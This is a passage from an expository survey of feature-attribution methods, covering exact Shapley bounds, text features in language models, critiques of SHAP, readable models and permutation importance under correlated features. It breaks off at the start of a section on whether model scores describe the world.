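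Boetius and colleagues compute lower and upper limits that are certain to contain the exact Shapley value, using techniques for proving that a neural network behaves safely. These techniques pass a range of values for each input through the network, layer by layer, and produce a range that must contain the output. For one feature, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Put all the coalitions of the other features into one group.
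2. Find limits on how much the feature could add to any coalition in the group.
3. Multiply the limits by the group's share of the Shapley weights. With several groups, add up the results.
4. Split a group in two, according to whether its coalitions contain some other feature, and return to step 2.

After the first split, each half has half the weight. If the feature adds between 1 and 3 in one half and between 2 and 4 in the other, its Shapley value is between 1.5 and 3.5. More splits narrow the range, and the analyst can stop at any chosen precision. For a linear model, the lower and upper limits are equal from the start. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and once a group lies within one piece, the algorithm doesn't need to split it again.

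The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, as the hardness results imply. But Boetius and colleagues report that, in tests on tabular data and images, it handled orders of magnitude more coalitions than previous exact methods could. They describe it as a first step, useful mainly for checking estimators and for cases that need high precision.

### Words and passages as features

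The features can also be pieces of text. An analyst might want to know which words made a language model classify a film review as positive, or which of 20 passages in a prompt its answer depended on. The payoff has to be a number, so the analyst can use the probability that the model assigns to "positive", or to the answer it originally gave.

Removing a word is less clearly defined. The analyst can delete it or replace it with a neutral placeholder. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "film" makes the sentence ungrammatical. The model's output may then change because of the bad grammar as well as the missing information, much as a model of medical costs may give odd predictions for a retired 23-year-old. Whole passages are easier to remove, since a prompt with 19 passages is as normal as one with 20.

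Deletion also makes each evaluation faster, because it takes only one call to the model, with no averaging. But calls to a large language model are slow, and texts are long. At 100 evaluations per feature, explaining a single output takes 2,000 calls for 20 passages, or 50,000 for 500 separate words. At one call per second, that is about half an hour for the passages and 14 hours for the words. Grouping words into sentences or passages saves most of this time, but the scores then can't show which word in a group mattered.

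Words in text often interact, as in "not good", and a 500-word prompt has 124,750 word pairs and more than 20 million triples. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, assume that only a few of these groups have much effect. They use the same +1 and −1 terms as OddSHAP and search for the few with large coefficients. ProxySPEX finds them by fitting boosted trees to the sampled coalitions, and OddSHAP uses ProxySPEX for its own search.

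If the assumption is wrong, scores computed from the few selected groups can stay wrong no matter how many calls the analyst makes. FourierSHAP, another method that relies on a small number of such terms, had the worst average rank of the 11 estimators that Fumagalli and colleagues compared. For DistilBERT, adding the correction to a fitted substitute cut its error from 58% of the random-order error to 5%. That problem had only 14 features, so the answer could be checked by evaluating all 16,384 coalitions, but this is impossible for a 500-word prompt.

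## The case against contribution scores as explanations

An accurately computed score can still be a poor explanation. An applicant rejected by a bank may want to know why, what would have to change, or whether the decision was fair. Critics argue that contribution scores are poor answers to such questions. Most of their objections concern Shapley values, because SHAP is the best-known way to score the features behind a single prediction.

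### Conditions meant for dividing money

The Shapley value rests on conditions written for players who divide a payoff. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that these conditions don't suit explanations. They object mainly to additivity. Someone who plays two games for money can add the two payments, but Kumar and colleagues see no clear meaning in the sum of two games when the players are features. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the condition "mathematically convenient".

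Kumar and colleagues drop additivity to see what it contributes. Without it, one rule that meets the other conditions gives nothing to features that never contribute and divides the total equally among the rest. In the worked example, where f = 2·x1 + x3, the scores for the row (1, 1, 1) would be 1.5, 0 and 1.5, even though X1 has twice the weight of X3. The Shapley values are 2, 0 and 1. So additivity makes good sense for models that are themselves sums, as Kumar and colleagues accept.

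Shapley values can give every feature in a product the same share, even when changing some features would affect the prediction much more than changing others. Suppose a model multiplies several independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is missing, the average prediction is 0, so only the full set of features can have a nonzero value, and each feature gets an equal share of it. For the model x1·x2 and the row (3, 0.5), the prediction is 1.5 and each feature gets 0.75. Yet raising x1 by 1 would add 0.5 to the prediction, while raising x2 by 1 would add 3.

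The equal Shapley shares don't help someone who wants to know which feature to change, but defenders of Shapley values have a good case for the arithmetic. The shares are correct as an account of removal, since returning either feature to its average brings the product down to 0. The interaction index would also show that the whole 1.5 comes from the pair. Additivity isn't essential either, because Young derived the same rule from strong monotonicity.

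Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into explanation, which finds that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP scores explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, which may be a value that no real case gets. A reference row gives a more realistic comparison, but each score is still an average over many combinations of values from that row and the row being explained, so it doesn't correspond to any one change.

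People also prefer some causes to others. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both, people tend to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with dividing the credit among all three. The conflict may be smaller than they suggest, because Shapley values can also give the temperature the most credit. If a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

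### Features that fix the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, judge scores against a definition from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if, with those features fixed at their values in the row, the prediction stays the same whatever possible values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if leaving out any member would allow the prediction to change. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

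Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small classifier to show how SHAP can conflict with this definition. Features 1 and 2 can each be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 12 possible rows. The classifier works as follows.

- If feature 1 is 1, the class is always 1.
- If feature 1 is 0, one row with feature 2 = 0 gets class 4, one row with feature 2 = 1 gets class 7, and the other four rows get class 0. Those four include both rows in which feature 3 is 2.

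The row to explain is (1, 1, 2), which the model assigns to class 1. Fixing feature 1 guarantees this class, but fixing only features 2 and 3 doesn't. So feature 1 is relevant, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

The SHAP scores here assume that all 12 rows are equally likely, so a coalition's value is the average class over the rows that match its known features.

| Known features | Average class |
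|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| Feature 2 | 5/3 |
| Feature 3 | 1/2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| Any coalition with feature 1 | 1 |

Weighting each feature's contributions as before, by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, gives these scores:

- Feature 1 adds −5/12 when it joins nobody, −2/3 when it joins feature 2, and 1/2 when it joins feature 3 or both. The weighted sum is 0.
- Feature 2 adds 1/4 when it joins nobody and nothing in any other case, so its score is 1/12, or about 0.08.
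- Feature 3 adds −11/12 when it joins nobody, −7/6 when it joins feature 2, and nothing once feature 1 is present. Its score is −0.5.

The only relevant feature gets a score of 0, and both irrelevant features get nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues give examples with continuous numerical models, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

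The main reply is that SHAP measures changes in an average, not sufficiency. Learning that feature 3 is 2 lowers the average class from about 1.42 to 0.5 because it rules out classes 4 and 7. Feature 1 gets 0 because it lowers the average in some orders and raises it in others, and these effects happen to cancel. The criticism still applies to anyone who reads a score of 0 as "no importance", the meaning Létoffé and colleagues find in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's original work.

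The example also depends on averaging class labels as if they were quantities. If the labels are only names, an analyst could rename classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3. The classifier would still group rows the same way, but feature 1's score would rise from 0 to 0.28, the highest of the three. If the analyst instead explained whether the row gets class 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the scores would be 0.5, 0 and 0. This removes the conflict in this example but not in general, because the proof for yes-or-no functions involves no class labels that could be renamed.

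Létoffé and colleagues fault the value function rather than Shapley's rule. Their *corrected SHAP scores* keep the rule but give a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small classifier, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. More generally, a feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also don't require the classes to have a numerical order.

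However, the correction discards information about size. In the worked example, only a coalition with both X1 and X3 guarantees the prediction, so the corrected scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which no longer reflect the double weight of X1. For numerical predictions, the analyst also has to decide how small a change to ignore.

The corrected scores aren't easier to compute, either. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. Nobody has found a fast exact method, so Létoffé and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling random orders of the features. Checking whether a coalition is sufficient is fast for several kinds of classifier but not for complex models. For those, their program checks only a sample of rows and accepts a coalition if no sampled row contradicts it. The program was faster than the SHAP software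 on six of eleven datasets, including images of handwritten digits, where it averaged 49 seconds and the SHAP software averaged 281. But a coalition that passes this check is only known to be sufficient for the sampled rows, and may not be for others.

A well-chosen reference row can also reconcile the two approaches. The row (0, 1, 2) differs from the explained row only in feature 1 and gets class 0. With this row as the reference, the ordinary Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves a more general result for yes-or-no outputs: if the reference row changes the output with no unnecessary changes to the features, the changed features share the credit equally and the others get none.

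### Guessing how a model responds to a change

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a positive score misleads. A model with one feature predicts 2 − (x − 1)², and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, while the average prediction is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. The prediction is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but this person might still conclude from the positive score that raising x would raise the prediction.

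*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure is widespread. Its main theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests, because it covers only methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method has local accuracy, meaning that its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. When the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

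Suppose a user wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near its present value, and can look only at the scores. Let p be the user's chance of answering correctly for the least favourable model whose output rises, and q the same chance for the least favourable model whose output falls. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so using the scores is not guaranteed to beat guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the row, such as responding to the feature or ignoring it.

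The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. One training row outside it is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near the row with flexible straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

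The proof works because a score depends on the model's behaviour far from the row. Suppose two models approve loans on income alone, and both give an applicant who earns 30,000 an approval probability of 0.6. Between 25,000 and 35,000, the probability rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Their predictions for much richer and poorer applicants can differ so that both models average 0.4 over all applicants. By completeness, income then gets the same score in both models, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the score can't show whether the probability rises or falls with income near 30,000. If we add features that the models ignore, a linear method still gives income the same score.

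The theorem concerns the worst-case model that an opponent could construct, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually fails on trained models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test rows per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the scores could predict which direction was better to move the feature and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the row, such as its slope or LIME, sometimes did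 much better on the tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

The test of direction was harsh because it treated a higher score as a reason to raise the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues chose it because published work uses the scores this way, but this reading fails even for linear models. In the worked example, raising X1 always raises the prediction, but X1 has a score of −2 in the row (−1, 1, 1) and 0 in the row (0, 1, 1). A careful user would divide the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which recovers the weight unless the difference is 0. Integrated Gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average, perhaps because no value lies below the minimum to reverse the score's sign. The results are a fair warning about common practice, but they don't show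 how well a more careful reading would do.

The conditions are easy to meet with neural networks and ordinary background data. Boosted trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so they don't meet the second condition as stated, but two boosted-tree models can still behave alike near a row and differently elsewhere. The best way to avoid the problem is to know more about the model, for example that it is linear, or to use reference rows close to the change in question. People use SHAP to forecast the effect of a change, though defenders can reply that it is meant to divide the gap between a prediction and the average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

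Their own advice is to define the task precisely and then query the model. To find out whether a feature affects the output near a row, the user can change the feature at random within the chosen range, run the model each time, and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature. If the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 within a feature change of 0.05, n random trials find a real effect with a probability of at least

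1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ.

Five trials give a 92% success rate with no false positives, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That many runs is practical for a small network but slow for a large language model.

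### Using a model that people can read

Some critics argue that people should make important decisions with models simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a scoring system that adds up a few points. An applicant can then follow the calculation and find the step that went against them. A readable model also removes the need for a separate explanation, which may misdescribe the model. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) quote Rudin, one of the inventors of model reliance, and her colleagues as saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws".

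Vidal and Ferry answer the objection that simple models predict less well by arguing that many practical tasks have no single best model. The *Rashomon set* consists of all the models of a given class that predict almost as well as the best one, and its members may use different features and have very different structures. If one of them is simple, it can be chosen with little loss of accuracy. In Breiman's data on the US Congress, for example, one vote was enough to predict party about as well as all 16, and a model with a single yes-or-no feature is easy to read.

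Finding the best simple model can take a lot of computation. For example, choosing the best small subset of features for a linear regression is NP-hard. But Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. By 2016, researchers could find the best sparse regression for problems with hundreds to a few thousand features. These models were easier to interpret and clearly more accurate than those from quicker methods such as the lasso.

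Some tasks may still have no accurate simple model, because a Rashomon set can be large without containing one. In Breiman's diabetes data, neither of the two pairs of features he tried predicted as well as all eight. Boosted trees also outperformed linear models in *Explainable AI for Trees*, although that comparison doesn't show how a carefully optimised rule list would have done. For images and text, where the features are pixels or words, a short readable formula is much harder to imagine. Vidal and Ferry accept that explanations made afterwards are particularly important where a transparent model isn't feasible.

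Even a readable model such as f = 2·x1 + x3 doesn't show that X2 could replace most of what X1 contributes. A biologist who wants to learn about genes would still need some measure of importance.

### Objections that reach the other scores

The objection to additivity concerns only Shapley values, because permutation importance and inclusion frequency don't rely on that condition. The argument from logical relevance concerns scores for single predictions, which the other two methods don't provide. But applying a global score to one row can lead to a similar mistake. In the small classifier, shuffling feature 3 causes errors among the rows where feature 1 is 0, so feature 3 has some permutation importance, although it is irrelevant to every row that gets class 1.

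The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover permutation importance or inclusion frequency either, because their scores don't add up to a prediction minus the average. But these two methods are no better at showing how the model responds to a change. Permutation importance ignores the direction of an effect, as split counts do. If the outcome and the model were both −2·X1 + X3, X1 would still score 8.

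The argument for readable models applies to all three kinds of score, because people use each to summarise models too large to read. A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also applies to all three. It states that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when many models predict about equally well. Suppose X2 were an exact copy of X1. The models 2·x1 + x3 and 2·x2 + x3 would then make the same predictions. A ranking faithful to each model would put X1 above X2 for the first and below it for the second. A ranking that stayed the same for both would have to misdescribe one of the models or leave X1 and X2 tied.

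## How to fill in a missing feature when features are correlated

When features are correlated, marginal and conditional sampling each have a serious drawback, and the problem affects both permutation importance and Shapley values.

Marginal sampling tests the model on cases that can't occur. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, shuffling a pregnancy column produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. Conditional sampling avoids such cases, but it makes a feature's score depend on its correlations with other features. As a result, a Shapley value can credit a feature the model never uses, and permutation importance can give a low score to a feature the model uses heavily.

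### Predictions for rows unlike the training data

Hooker and Mentch ran a simulation to find out how much harm the impossible cases do. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, feature 6 had a weight of 0, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model to 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 such datasets.

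When the features were independent, all three models ranked them in order of weight. Hooker and Mentch then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the formula. The linear model's ranking stayed the same. The forest and the network ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, although all five have the same weight, and often above feature 9, which has a larger one. In a follow-up that varied the sample size, adding rows eliminated the effect when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

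A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends only on feature 1, but feature 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. Almost no training rows therefore combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. Shuffling feature 2 creates many such rows.

A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf, and every leaf contains at least one training row, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend to the diagonal. In some trees it reaches rows where both features are high, and the prediction is about right. In others it reaches rows where both are low, and the prediction is much too low. The forest averages the predictions of both kinds of tree, so its prediction in the corner depends partly on feature 2, although the outcome doesn't. Shuffling feature 2 then raises the loss, which makes the feature look important.

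Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that their predictions agreed near the diagonal but varied widely away from it. Shuffling moves rows into the region where predictions are erratic, which raises the apparent importance of the correlated features.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. The correlated pair again scored too high with their forest, but with their neural network it scored about the same as when the features were independent. So not every neural network has this problem, and whether one does probably depends on how smoothly it extrapolates beyond its training data.

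The error can also go in the other direction. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) generated 10,000 rows in which features 2 and 3 were correlated at 0.9 and had equally strong effects of their own. Feature 2 also interacted with another feature, so it should have scored higher. Permutation importance ranked the two correctly for a neural network but put feature 3 first for a random forest. Both models had an R² of about 0.97 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. Held-out rows are realistic, so an ordinary accuracy check doesn't reveal how a model extrapolates.

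Borgonovo and colleagues found much larger errors in the Boston housing data, a standard benchmark with 506 rows and 13 features. Their linear regression, which included the product of each pair of features, predicted house values well, with an R² of about 0.92 on test data. But shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the average squared error by about 220, although the variance of house values is only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic values, the increase was 0.72. For the crime rate, the same restriction reduced the increase from about 95 to 0.65.

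SHAP had the same problem. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the property-tax rate got a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate it was about −1,000, which is a price of minus one million dollars. The product of two features can become enormous when they take values that never occur together, so a model that includes such products can go wrong in a way that a plain linear model doesn't.

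The forest that Borgonovo and colleagues fitted to the same data was little affected. A regression forest averages outcomes from the training data, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of those outcomes, and it can't predict a house price of minus a million dollars. Extrapolation can still make a forest rank features wrongly, as in the simulations.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, test whether a forest is extrapolating by adding a column of random numbers to the data before training. After shuffling a feature, they measure how far each altered row is from the training rows in the leaves it reaches, and compare this with the distance after shuffling the random column. If the feature's distance is clearly larger, the forest is extrapolating. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.75, the test gave p-values of about 0.0001 for the pair and typically above 0.5 for the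 independent features. The test becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows, because in high dimensions all rows are about equally far apart, so they suggest combining features into groups first.

### Shuffling among similar rows

In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values for other features. In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but this is because some hospitals treat sicker patients. Among hospitals whose patients are equally ill, the complication rate is not associated with deaths, so shuffling it only among those hospitals shows that it adds little once severity is known.

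This method is called conditional permutation importance. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe how it works in a random forest.

1. Test which other features are associated with the feature to be scored, and keep those whose association passes a chosen threshold.
2. In each tree, find all the split points on those features and use them to divide the rows into cells.
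3. Shuffle the feature's values within each cell, using only the tree's out-of-bag rows, and measure the rise in error as usual.

With a stricter threshold, fewer features define the cells, and the score moves closer to ordinary permutation importance. Debeer and Strobl recommend choosing the threshold to suit the question. Suppose a company has developed two screening tests for a disease and can use only one. If the test will be used alone, the company should pick the one more strongly associated with the disease. If it will be used alongside an existing test, the company needs a more conditional score to show what each new test would add.

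Zhu and Apley point out that when a feature is correlated with many others, the cells must be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within a wide cell can still produce unrealistic combinations of feature values.

*Residual shuffling* doesn't need cells and works with any model. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the feature from all the others, then calculates each row's residual, which is the feature's actual value minus the predicted one. The analyst shuffles the residuals across the rows and adds each one to the prediction for its new row.

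In the worked example, where f = 2·x1 + x3 and X1 and X2 correlate at 0.9, the best prediction of X1 is 0.9·X2, and the residual has variance 0.19. Shuffling residuals changes X1 by the difference between two independent residuals, whose square averages 2·0.19 = 0.38. The weight of 2 on X1 multiplies this by 4, so the loss rises by 1.52, compared with 8 under ordinary permutation. X2 still scores 0 because f ignores it, and X3 still scores 2 because no other feature helps to predict it.

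The conditional scores are exactly twice the refitting scores of 0.76, 0 and 1. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that this factor of 2 holds whenever the loss is squared error and the model is the best possible one. Apart from that factor, conditional permutation and refitting both measure what a feature adds to all the others.

Residual shuffling assumes that the residuals don't depend on the other features. Suppose incomes vary much more among 50-year-olds than among 20-year-olds. Shuffling could then give a 20-year-old a residual of −40,000 and so a negative income. Borgonovo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two features that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. After residual shuffling, most of the new points were close to the original ones, but some had values below 0 or above 1.

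One solution is to first replace each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96. The method then shuffles residuals on this scale and converts the results back, which always gives values within the feature's observed range. The new rows are guaranteed to follow the same distribution as the real ones only if the transformed features are jointly normal.

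Another option is to replace the feature with a *knockoff*, an artificial copy generated without using the outcome. Knockoffs imitate the relationships among the original features closely enough that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. The analyst then measures how much the loss rises when the knockoff replaces the original. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) describes a test by Watson and Wright that uses knockoffs in this way to decide whether a group of features improves predictions beyond what some other features already provide.

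The methods don't always agree. When Borgonovo and colleagues used knockoffs on the Boston data after the same transformation, the score for zoning fell from 220 to only 54, instead of to 0.72. Both methods use a model of how the features vary together, and if that model is poor, some of the extrapolation can remain. But in the ten-feature simulation, where the distribution was known, Hooker and Mentch computed conditional permutation importance and three scores based on retraining, and all four gave much the same ranking for forests, networks and linear models.

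### Whether conditional scores are too low

Conditional scores fall as correlation rises, even if the model stays the same. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the true conditional importance of features 1 and 2 from the formula. It was 0.1667 for each when the two were independent and 0.0332 when their correlation was 0.9. The second value is lower than the score of feature 7, which has half the weight of either. In the worked example, X1 ranks below X3, as it did after refitting.

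Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and still recommend conditional scores over ordinary permutation. Zhu and Apley consider the effect just as harmful as extrapolation. They worry most about cases where somebody may later change the features separately. Suppose farmers in a dataset nearly always apply two fertilisers together, and each one raises the yield. Both would have conditional scores close to 0, and a farmer might conclude that neither does anything.

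The low scores correctly measure what a feature adds to the others, but they are easy to misread. Simulations with forests also show distortion in both directions. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) compared correlated and uncorrelated features that had equally strong effects in the formula that generated the data. Ordinary permutation scores were higher for the correlated features. Conditional scores were higher for the uncorrelated ones when several features were available at each split, although these scores varied a great deal.

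Zhu and Apley want a score that reflects a feature's weight in the model and doesn't require extrapolation. They use accumulated local effects (ALE), which rely on small changes to real rows.

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each row in an interval, move the feature from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, keep everything else the same, and record the change in the prediction.
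3. Average these changes within each interval, and add up the averages from left to right to get a curve.
4. Take the variance of the curve over the data as the feature's importance.

In the worked example, moving X1 across an interval of width 0.1 always changes the prediction by 0.2. The curve is therefore a straight line with a slope of 2, and its variance, which is X1's score, is 4. X2 scores 0 and X3 scores 1. All three scores are half the ordinary permutation scores, but no row is moved far from its original position. The curve leaves out interactions. To include them, Zhu and Apley add up the changes along many paths, each linking similar rows, instead of averaging within each interval first. Both versions take only two model runs per row for each feature.

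One test of the scores used 100 neural networks, each trained on 200 rows with two highly correlated features that should have been about equally important. ALE scores varied much less from one network to the next than permutation or marginal Shapley scores. In the worst case for the Shapley scores, one feature got 0.689 and the other 0.005. In the worst case for ALE, the scores were 0.379 and 0.202. In the simulation with 10,000 rows, the version of ALE that includes interactions also gave similar scores for the forest, the boosted trees and the network.

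These comparisons assume that a feature's score should reflect only its direct effect on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues instead took conditional importance as the truth, and so judged ALE differently. They tried two ALE-based scores of their own. One was far from the true values and depended on the number of intervals. The other ranked features 1 and 2 as if they were uncorrelated, which Zhu and Apley would count as a success.

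Borgonovo and colleagues describe a *decorrelated* importance that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed in 2023. It measures how much a feature would matter if it kept its own distribution but became independent of the others. It is zero only if the function doesn't depend on the feature. For a model that predicts perfectly, ordinary permutation importance under squared error is exactly twice this quantity, so the decorrelated scores in the worked example are 4, 0 and 1. On this view, ordinary permutation importance measures something sensible that is hard to estimate, because the analyst needs reliable predictions for combinations of feature values that are rare or absent in the data.

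The *disentangled* importance of Du and colleagues has a different aim. It divides the information that correlated features share, instead of ignoring it or counting it as redundant. The method replaces the features with the same number of independent ones, scores those, and passes the scores back to the originals. In the worked example, it replaces X1 and X2 with independent features Z1 and Z2, where

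X1 = 0.85·Z1 + 0.53·Z2 and X2 = 0.53·Z1 + 0.85·Z2.

The part of Y that comes from X1 is then 2·X1 = 1.69·Z1 + 1.06·Z2, so Z1 accounts for 2.87 units of variance and Z2 for 1.13. X1 gets 0.85², or 72%, of Z1's variance and 28% of Z2's, for a total of 2.38. X2 gets 28% of Z1's and 72% of Z2's, for a total of 1.62. With X3 at 1, these values equal the Shapley shares of explained variance.

| Score for f = 2·x1 + x3 | X1 | X2 | X3 |
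|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 1.52 | 0 | 2 |
| ALE, and decorrelated importance | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Disentangled importance | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 |

Du and colleagues intend their scores for problems such as gene studies, where many genes in the same pathway reflect one underlying signal and a biologist wants to see all of them. They say the scores are not meant for choosing which features to keep. Dropping X2 would lose nothing, despite its score of 1.62. The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the independent features.

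### The dispute over Shapley values

Conditional permutation gives X2 a score of 0, but conditional Shapley values don't. When conditional permutation scores X2, every other feature is known, so X2 isn't needed to infer X1. A Shapley value also uses coalitions in which X2 is known and X1 is absent, and there X2 provides information about X1.

At the row (1, 1, 1), the expected prediction rises from 0 to 1.8 if X2 is added first, and adding X1 afterwards raises it by only 0.2. If X1 is added before X2, X1 adds 2 and X2 adds nothing. X3 always adds 1. Averaged over the orders, the contributions of X1, X2 and X3 are 1.1, 0.9 and 1, compared with 2, 0 and 1 under marginal sampling.

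Other rows, such as (0, 1, 0), give stranger results. The model predicts 0 there, which is also its average prediction, and every marginal score is 0, but the conditional scores are −0.9, 0.9 and 0. X2 gets a positive score because its value is associated with a high prediction, and X1 gets a negative score because its value brings the expected prediction back down to 0.

The effect persists in a global summary. Zhu and Apley derive a formula for the average squared conditional score in a linear model. In the worked example, it gives 1.57 for X1, 0.81 for X2 and 1 for X3, so X2, which is absent from the model, scores almost as much as X3, which is present. As the correlation between X1 and X2 approaches 1, their scores converge.

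Zhu and Apley report that Janzing and colleagues (2020) objected to conditional sampling because it can credit features the model doesn't use. The case for marginal sampling is that an explanation of a model should treat its inputs as separate, because they are only numbers. Changing the age a model receives doesn't change the retirement status it receives, even though the two are closely linked in real people.

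Aas, Jullum and Løland, by contrast, argued against marginal sampling for work on financial risk. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the argument, marginal sampling evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in real data, and it can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Frye and colleagues likewise developed Shapley values that fill in missing features only with values that form realistic combinations.

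The Boston house with a SHAP value of 448 illustrates the disagreement. A supporter of marginal sampling can say that the score is accurate, because the regression formula does produce absurd predictions for absurd inputs. A critic can reply that nobody will ever enter those inputs, and that the score reveals almost nothing about how the model values actual houses. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether an explanation should cover the whole function or only its behaviour on cases that occur.

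There are more than two options. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) listed at least four different Shapley values for explaining a model. Methods also differ in how they draw several absent features at once. Marginal sampling usually takes them all from the same real row, which keeps their relationships with one another. The *joint-marginal* variant draws each one separately, so it produces even more impossible cases. Yet in a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest.

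Researchers disagree on which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal sampling by default. Two analysts who report "Shapley values" for the same model and data may therefore have computed different quantities.

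Conditional sampling adds more work to Shapley values than to permutation importance. Conditional permutation requires one model of each feature given all the others. Conditional Shapley values require the distribution of the absent features given the known ones for every coalition, and with ten features there are 1,022 coalitions in which some features are known and others absent.

Chen and colleagues choose the sampling method according to its purpose, with marginal sampling for the bank's rejected applicant and conditional sampling for the cancer researcher. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* agrees that conditional sampling suits questions about information in the data, and treats the extrapolation caused by marginal sampling as a real drawback for those questions.

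Those who need to explain a model still face the extrapolation problem under this rule. The applicant's marginal scores may still depend on how the bank's model treats people who couldn't exist. Using one realistic reference row reduces the problem, but the coalitions still mix values from two people. Auditors have another reason to be careful, because Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's owner can mislead them by exploiting an explanation method's reliance on impossible cases.

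## Whether a score about a model tells us about the world

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict a disease, and blood pressure gets a high score. Readers might draw any of three conclusions from it:

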